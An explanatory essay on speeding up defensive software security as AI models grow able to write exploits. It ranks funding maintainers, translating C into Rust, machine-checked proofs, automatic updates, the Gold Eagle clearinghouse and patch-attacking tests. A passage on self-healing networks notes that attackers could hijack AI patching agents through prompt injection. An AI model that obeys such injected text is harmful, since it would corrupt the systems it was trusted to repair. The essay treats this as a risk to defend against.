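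| Defensive | Protects people without changing the risky technology | A vaccine | A patch |
| Substitute | Offers similar benefits with less risk | Wind power | A program rewritten in a safer language |

The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are "sometimes viable". In a shorter summary of the paper, they also see merit in counting methods and institutions as technologies. Under this wider definition, paying the people who repair software would also qualify.

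Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a related idea, *defensive acceleration* or d/acc, in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants faster work on protection against physical attack, disease, cyberattack and misinformation. He worries that safety measures run by a central authority will concentrate power, so he favours defences that anybody can use without permission. Project Glasswing fits Bostrom's version better than Buterin's, because a company decides who is responsible enough to have the model.

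Buterin advocates speeding up defence, but he thinks it may also be necessary to slow AI development. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he considered what to do if very powerful AI arrives before the defences are ready. He suggested making the users, sellers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that was not enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

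### The premise that dual use threatens

Applied to software, the argument runs:

1. Attackers will eventually get powerful AI tools, because nobody can keep those tools scarce for good.
2. The tools will do less harm if protection is in place before they spread.
3. People can tell in advance which technologies will mostly protect and which will mostly harm. (*Dual use threatens this premise.*)
4. Governments, companies and funders can change how soon each technology arrives.

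The conclusion is that they should speed up the protective technologies and, where possible, delay the harmful ones.

If the same skill serves both attack and defence, it may not be possible to separate protective technologies from harmful ones. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits to the same general improvements that made it better at writing patches, so the two abilities are about as closely linked as two technologies can be. Some protections, such as P2PATCH's attacks on new patches, even require the harmful skill to exist first. A funder therefore couldn't usefully classify "AI that understands code" as either protective or harmful.

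People are also bad at predicting who will benefit. In 1995 newspapers expected SATAN to arm malicious hackers, but it is now remembered as an early security scanner. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up because it could help with other dangers, though he accepted that it would bring its own. Sandberg mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people rarely understand a technology's effects while it is still easy to change. The jump in exploit-writing ability from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview showed that AI developers face this problem on a scale of weeks.

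Competition makes delay difficult. Sandberg reviewed past attempts to ban or restrict technologies and found that none of the bans was completely effective. Such attempts tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can make and enforce the decision. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap and easy to copy, many people want it, and many organisations are involved. The US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed largely because code is easy to move. Training the largest AI models needs big, visible data centres, but anybody can copy an open-weight model once its developer releases it.

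The case against delay is weaker for software than for Bostrom's self-replicating machines, where a single breach could kill everyone. One criminal group with a good model can do serious but limited damage, and a hospital that patches its systems during the delay is still safer. A restriction that some attackers evade can therefore be worth having for a few months, but it isn't enough on its own.

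The main reply to all three objections is to speed up particular applications instead of the underlying skill. A funder can ask what a project will produce and who could misuse it. A library with its memory errors removed protects everyone who runs it, and an attacker can't use it to attack anyone. Its effect is easier to predict than that of a better coding model, and it protects its users whether or not a rival company shows restraint.

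This reply doesn't fully separate defence from attack, because better coding models make it cheaper to rewrite a library with AI but also help attackers. Somebody still has to choose the library, pay for the work and persuade people to install the result. Companies already compete to build better coding models, whereas nobody earns much by repairing a widely used free library. Additional money could therefore make the most difference to timing if it is spent on such repairs.

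### Six candidates

The reply is only as good as the applications it recommends. The table ranks six of them, starting with the one that would help attackers least.

| Candidate | What an attacker could gain | Published cost or scale |
|---|---|---|
| Money and staff for maintainers | A chance to join a project under false pretences | $3.9 million pledged after Heartbleed |
| Translating old code into safer languages | Hints about errors in the old version | $100 million proposed for 100 million lines |
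| Machine-checked proofs | An input that breaks the program, when a proof fails | About 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, before AI could help |
| Automatic updating | A way to send malicious code to many users at once | 90 per cent of machines in seven days, for one Microsoft service |
| A national clearinghouse | A large store of unpatched flaws | Existing government resources |
| Tests that attack each patch | Working exploits, and a tool for writing more | About $2 per flaw |

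The order of the last three is debatable, since a hijacked update could do more damage in a day than a tool for testing patches would in a year. But a company can guard an update system and a government can guard a database, whereas a tool that writes exploits works for anyone who runs it.

### Paying the people who do the repairs

A maintainer with more time can check reports, write patches and review patches from other people. Before the Heartbleed bug, the OpenSSL project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working on it full time. Afterwards, technology companies pledged $3.9 million over three years to the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for neglected open-source projects. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. The sum pledged was tiny compared with the value of the websites that relied on the software.

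The shortage of time is now more serious. Katie Moussouris notes in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* (July 2026) that maintainers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs that Anthropic had reported. By the end of November, the share patched was about one in eight. Moussouris argues that the difficulty is the process for investigating and repairing bugs, and that finding them was never the bottleneck.

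A rough calculation suggests that the labour of checking and fixing flaws would be cheap by the AI industry's standards. Anthropic has disclosed about 4,500 flaws in open-source software that have no confirmed patch. If each took one working day to check, fix and release, clearing them would take about 20 person-years. At $200,000 a year, that is $4 million, compared with the $100 million in model credits Anthropic promised to Glasswing members. Checking the 31,000 candidate flaws still unreviewed in early November, at half a day each, would take another 70 person-years, or $14 million.

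Those figures could easily be several times too low. Some flaws take weeks to fix, and just deciding whether a report matters can take days. Even with funding, it takes time to find or train people who know a particular program. A volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings may not want to give up a day job for a one-year grant. Still, it is hard to see why so much more money should go to running the model than to acting on its results.

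Attackers gain almost no skill from such spending, but they might apply for the jobs it creates. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression library that most versions of Linux include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful work for about two years, winning the trust of an overworked volunteer who then shared control of the project. A fund that quickly hired hundreds of strangers would run a similar risk. The case also supports funding maintainers, because a project with several paid reviewers would have been harder to take over than one that depended on a single volunteer.

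Moussouris doubts that voluntary funding will be enough. She wants governments to fund maintainers, consider making commercial software vendors liable for flaws, and require companies to spend a percentage of their closed-source profits on the open-source libraries they use. Liability would give vendors a financial reason to repair those libraries. If lawmakers worded the rules badly, though, vendors might stop using code they couldn't afford to check.

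### Translating old code

Much of the world's most important software is written in C or C++, languages that let a program read or change memory it should not touch. In a *memory-safe* language such as Rust, the compiler rejects many programs that could make this mistake, and the finished program checks for other memory mistakes as it runs. A Rust version of OpenSSL's heartbeat code would normally have stopped when it reached the end of the data, instead of sending out whatever came next in memory.

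In 2024, DARPA announced a research programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), which aims to translate C automatically into the kind of Rust that a skilled programmer would write. This is difficult because C code leaves out information that Rust requires. For example, a C function may receive the address of some data without its length or any indication of which part of the program should free the memory afterwards. A translator has to work this out from the rest of the program. Older tools avoided the problem by producing Rust with the safety checks largely switched off, so the result had the same flaws as the original.

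The *Great Refactor*, a 2025 proposal by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would use AI to do this for critical open-source libraries. The proposed budget is $100 million to secure 100 million lines of code by 2030, about a dollar a line. That is very cheap if it includes the testing, since a human programmer might produce a few dozen finished lines in a day.

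TRACTOR and the Great Refactor are plans to do this on a large scale. The best evidence that safer languages work comes from Google's Android. Google reported that memory errors made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24 per cent in 2024 and less than 20 per cent in 2025. It achieved this mostly by writing new code in safer languages and leaving the old code alone. Google reasoned that developers gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so most of the danger is in new code.

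If that is right, translating old code is a poor use of $100 million. But Google's reasoning partly reflects a time when old flaws were harder to find, and AI models have since found some that had survived for decades. The value of translation depends on how many such flaws remain. If Chauvin is right that recent models have found most of the severe ones in the code they examined, searching the rest of the world's code with the same models would be much cheaper than rewriting it. If each new model finds flaws that earlier models missed, removing memory errors altogether looks like the better investment, because there would be none left for later models to find.

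A translation tool gives attackers little help. It may flag places in the old program where it can't prove that the memory use is safe, and some of those will be vulnerabilities. But a complete rewrite changes every line, so an attacker who compares it with the original learns much less than from a one-line patch.

Rewriting also creates new mistakes. In October 2025, a bug in a Rust version of some basic Linux tools, which Ubuntu had just adopted, stopped some computers from checking for updates automatically. Translating code also doesn't fix mistakes of logic, such as the invoice shop's missing check.

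### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proof can deal with both kinds of flaw. Somebody writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. For the invoice shop, the specification might include the rule that only an invoice's owner or an accountant may see it. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the code obeys the specification for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

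Checked proofs of repairs could remove one of the attackers' main advantages. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call success in attack "self-certifying" because a working exploit shows that the attack succeeded. A checked proof makes a repair self-certifying too, at least with respect to the specification. Developers could also use proof checking as an automatic reward in training, and a patch that only hides the symptom would not receive it.

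The traditional obstacle to proving software correct is the amount of labour it takes. In 2009 an Australian team completed a correctness proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system. The code had about 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000. The work took roughly 20 person-years, including the development of tools that later projects could reuse. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would need about 2,300 person-years. Most software also changes far more often than seL4, and each change can break part of a proof.

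Proofs have become practical for small, critical components. Firefox has included cryptographic code with machine-checked proofs since 2017. Language models are now good at writing such proofs in mathematics, which should make proofs about software take much less work. The specification would still need careful human attention. A programmer who forgets that invoices belong to particular customers may also leave this out of the specification, and the flawed program would then pass the proof checker.

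*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) reported 16 bugs in three systems that came with proofs of correctness. The bugs occurred because the proofs relied on false assumptions, for example about the surrounding software.

An attacker could try to prove that somebody else's program is safe and see where the proof fails. A failed proof sometimes yields an input that breaks the rule being proved, which is a first step towards an exploit. But the attacker would first have to write a specification for the program, and asking a model to look for flaws is usually much easier. Proofs rank just below translation because their risk is a little more direct, though it disappears if the maker completes the proof before releasing the program.

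### Updates that install themselves

Automatic updating gives attackers less time to exploit the flaws that a patch reveals. It requires no skill at finding or exploiting flaws, so attackers learn nothing from it. But anyone who gets control of the update system can use it to deliver malicious software.

In 2026, intruders broke into systems belonging to the developers of Nx, a set of programming tools, according to an alert in *US CERT Current Activity*. A malicious version of the developers' add-on for a popular code editor then went out through the editor's automatic updates, so users could receive it without doing anything. The intruders used it to get into the device of an employee at GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and copied some of GitHub's internal code.

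Waiting a few days before installing an update gives other people time to notice if it is malicious. If the update is genuine and fixes a security flaw, the delay also gives attackers time to exploit that flaw, and they may now need only hours. A company could install security fixes at once and delay everything else, but an intruder who controls the release system can label any update a security fix. Requiring two people to approve every release would help, because stealing one developer's account would no longer be enough to publish a malicious update.

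Schneier describes a more ambitious version, a "self-healing" network in which AI agents look for flaws in all the software an organisation runs and patch them without waiting for the vendor. The agents might first test each patch on an AI-made copy of the organisation's systems, which could shorten patching delays at places like hospitals. Software licences would have to change, because vendors currently decide when patches appear, and someone would have to accept liability when a patch broke something.

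Such agents would also be a new target. Attackers could feed them misleading text that changes their behaviour (prompt injection), and Schneier is unsure whether anyone will ever fully prevent this. An agent with permission to change every program in a hospital would be a much more valuable target than a code editor's update system. Ordinary automatic updates are therefore the better investment for now. They already work well for browsers and laptops, but many routers and other household devices still lack them.

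### The American clearinghouse

In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports that President Trump had ordered on 2 June. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, it belongs to the Treasury and has support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. It is meant to check reports, merge duplicates, stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, and get the most urgent patches to the people who need them. Participation is voluntary.

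The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking reports, using existing authorities and resources. It promised a speed and scale never seen before but gave no figures. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that the system works within VINCE, a platform that already handles private disclosures, and that CISA intends it to supplement private efforts.

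A month later it was still unclear how much Gold Eagle would achieve. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Moussouris warns that CERT/CC, which will handle the reports, lacks the money for enough analysts. Without more funding, reports could wait for weeks or months. Alex Stamos, a security executive, sees no need for the clearinghouse and would prefer to rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships. At least three private schemes with overlapping aims started around the same time.

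Gold Eagle's most promising job is telling people about patches. The government knows a good deal about which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, so it can advise a power company on what to fix first, or on how to protect a machine that nobody can patch. The clearinghouse could also let others know when users write their own patches for old versions that the developers no longer support. Moussouris objects that one central body can't choose the right order of fixes for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency, because much depends on how each one uses its software. The government could still tell a hospital what attackers are doing elsewhere, which the hospital can't find out for itself.

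CyberScoop published a proposal to make the clearinghouse more useful to open-source maintainers. The clearinghouse would help write guidelines for reviewing and releasing patches faster, and the government would encourage companies that use open-source code to contribute money, engineers or AI-written patches. These measures would address the labour shortage more directly than collecting reports does.

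An intruder who broke into a clearinghouse's database would get details of many serious unpatched flaws at once, instead of having to break into a thousand separate projects. The longer flaws go unpatched, the more of them the database holds. If 100 valid reports arrive each day and each flaw stays unpatched for 60 days, the database holds 6,000 usable flaws at any time, compared with 500 if maintainers patch them in five days. A clearinghouse that collects reports faster than anyone can repair the flaws could therefore make matters worse, which is a good reason to pay for analysts and maintainers before expanding it.

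### Testing patches by attacking them

Better tests come last in the ranking because they need the skill that defenders would most like to keep from attackers. Somebody could run a system such as P2PATCH on a published fix for a program they don't own and get a working exploit if the fix left a gap.

A company could reduce this risk by running the tests as a service that tells a maintainer whether a patch failed and which part of the code to look at, without handing over the exploit. It could also check that the customer maintains the program. Attackers with a capable open-weight model could build their own version, so these precautions would at best delay them.

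Such tests would still be among the most useful things to develop. A good test would let defenders try many times and keep whatever works, as attackers already can. On CWE-bench, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that the best single agent solved 198 of 250 tasks in at least one of its four attempts, while the three leading agents together solved 226. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 33 programs that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra repaired 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. A maintainer with several models would gain a lot from this variety, but only with a test that can pick out the correct patch.

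Writing those tests takes considerable work. For CWE-bench, panels of AI agents inspected patches, and the researchers reviewed cases where the panels disagreed with the automatic test. As a result, they added checks for incomplete repairs and removed checks that wrongly required one particular solution. The hardest categories for the agents being tested included logins and the handling of requests from untrusted users, where the best agent succeeded less than 60 per cent of the time. The invoice shop's missing check is a similar flaw.

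### How soon each could help

The defensive measures that help attackers least are not always the quickest. Extra staff can start on the backlog within months, but the Great Refactor was planned to run until 2030, and proofs for large programs may take longer. The head start from Mythos Preview seems to have lasted little more than half a year. Bostrom wanted defences to be in place before a dangerous capability reached many hands. For flaw-finding, this has already failed to happen for most of the world's software.

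In the short run, defenders have to rely partly on dual-use tools, including the exploit-writing tests at the bottom of the ranking. If defenders refused to develop these tools, maintainers couldn't properly check their patches, and attackers would keep improving their own tools. The slower projects are still worth starting now, particularly for new code, where a programmer can choose a safer language without translating existing code.

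If defenders succeed in removing vulnerabilities from software, Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on deceiving people and stealing passwords, which don't depend on those vulnerabilities. AI already helps with deception by producing convincing fake voices and videos. A hospital with perfectly written software would still need to train employees to handle a call from somebody who sounds exactly like their manager.
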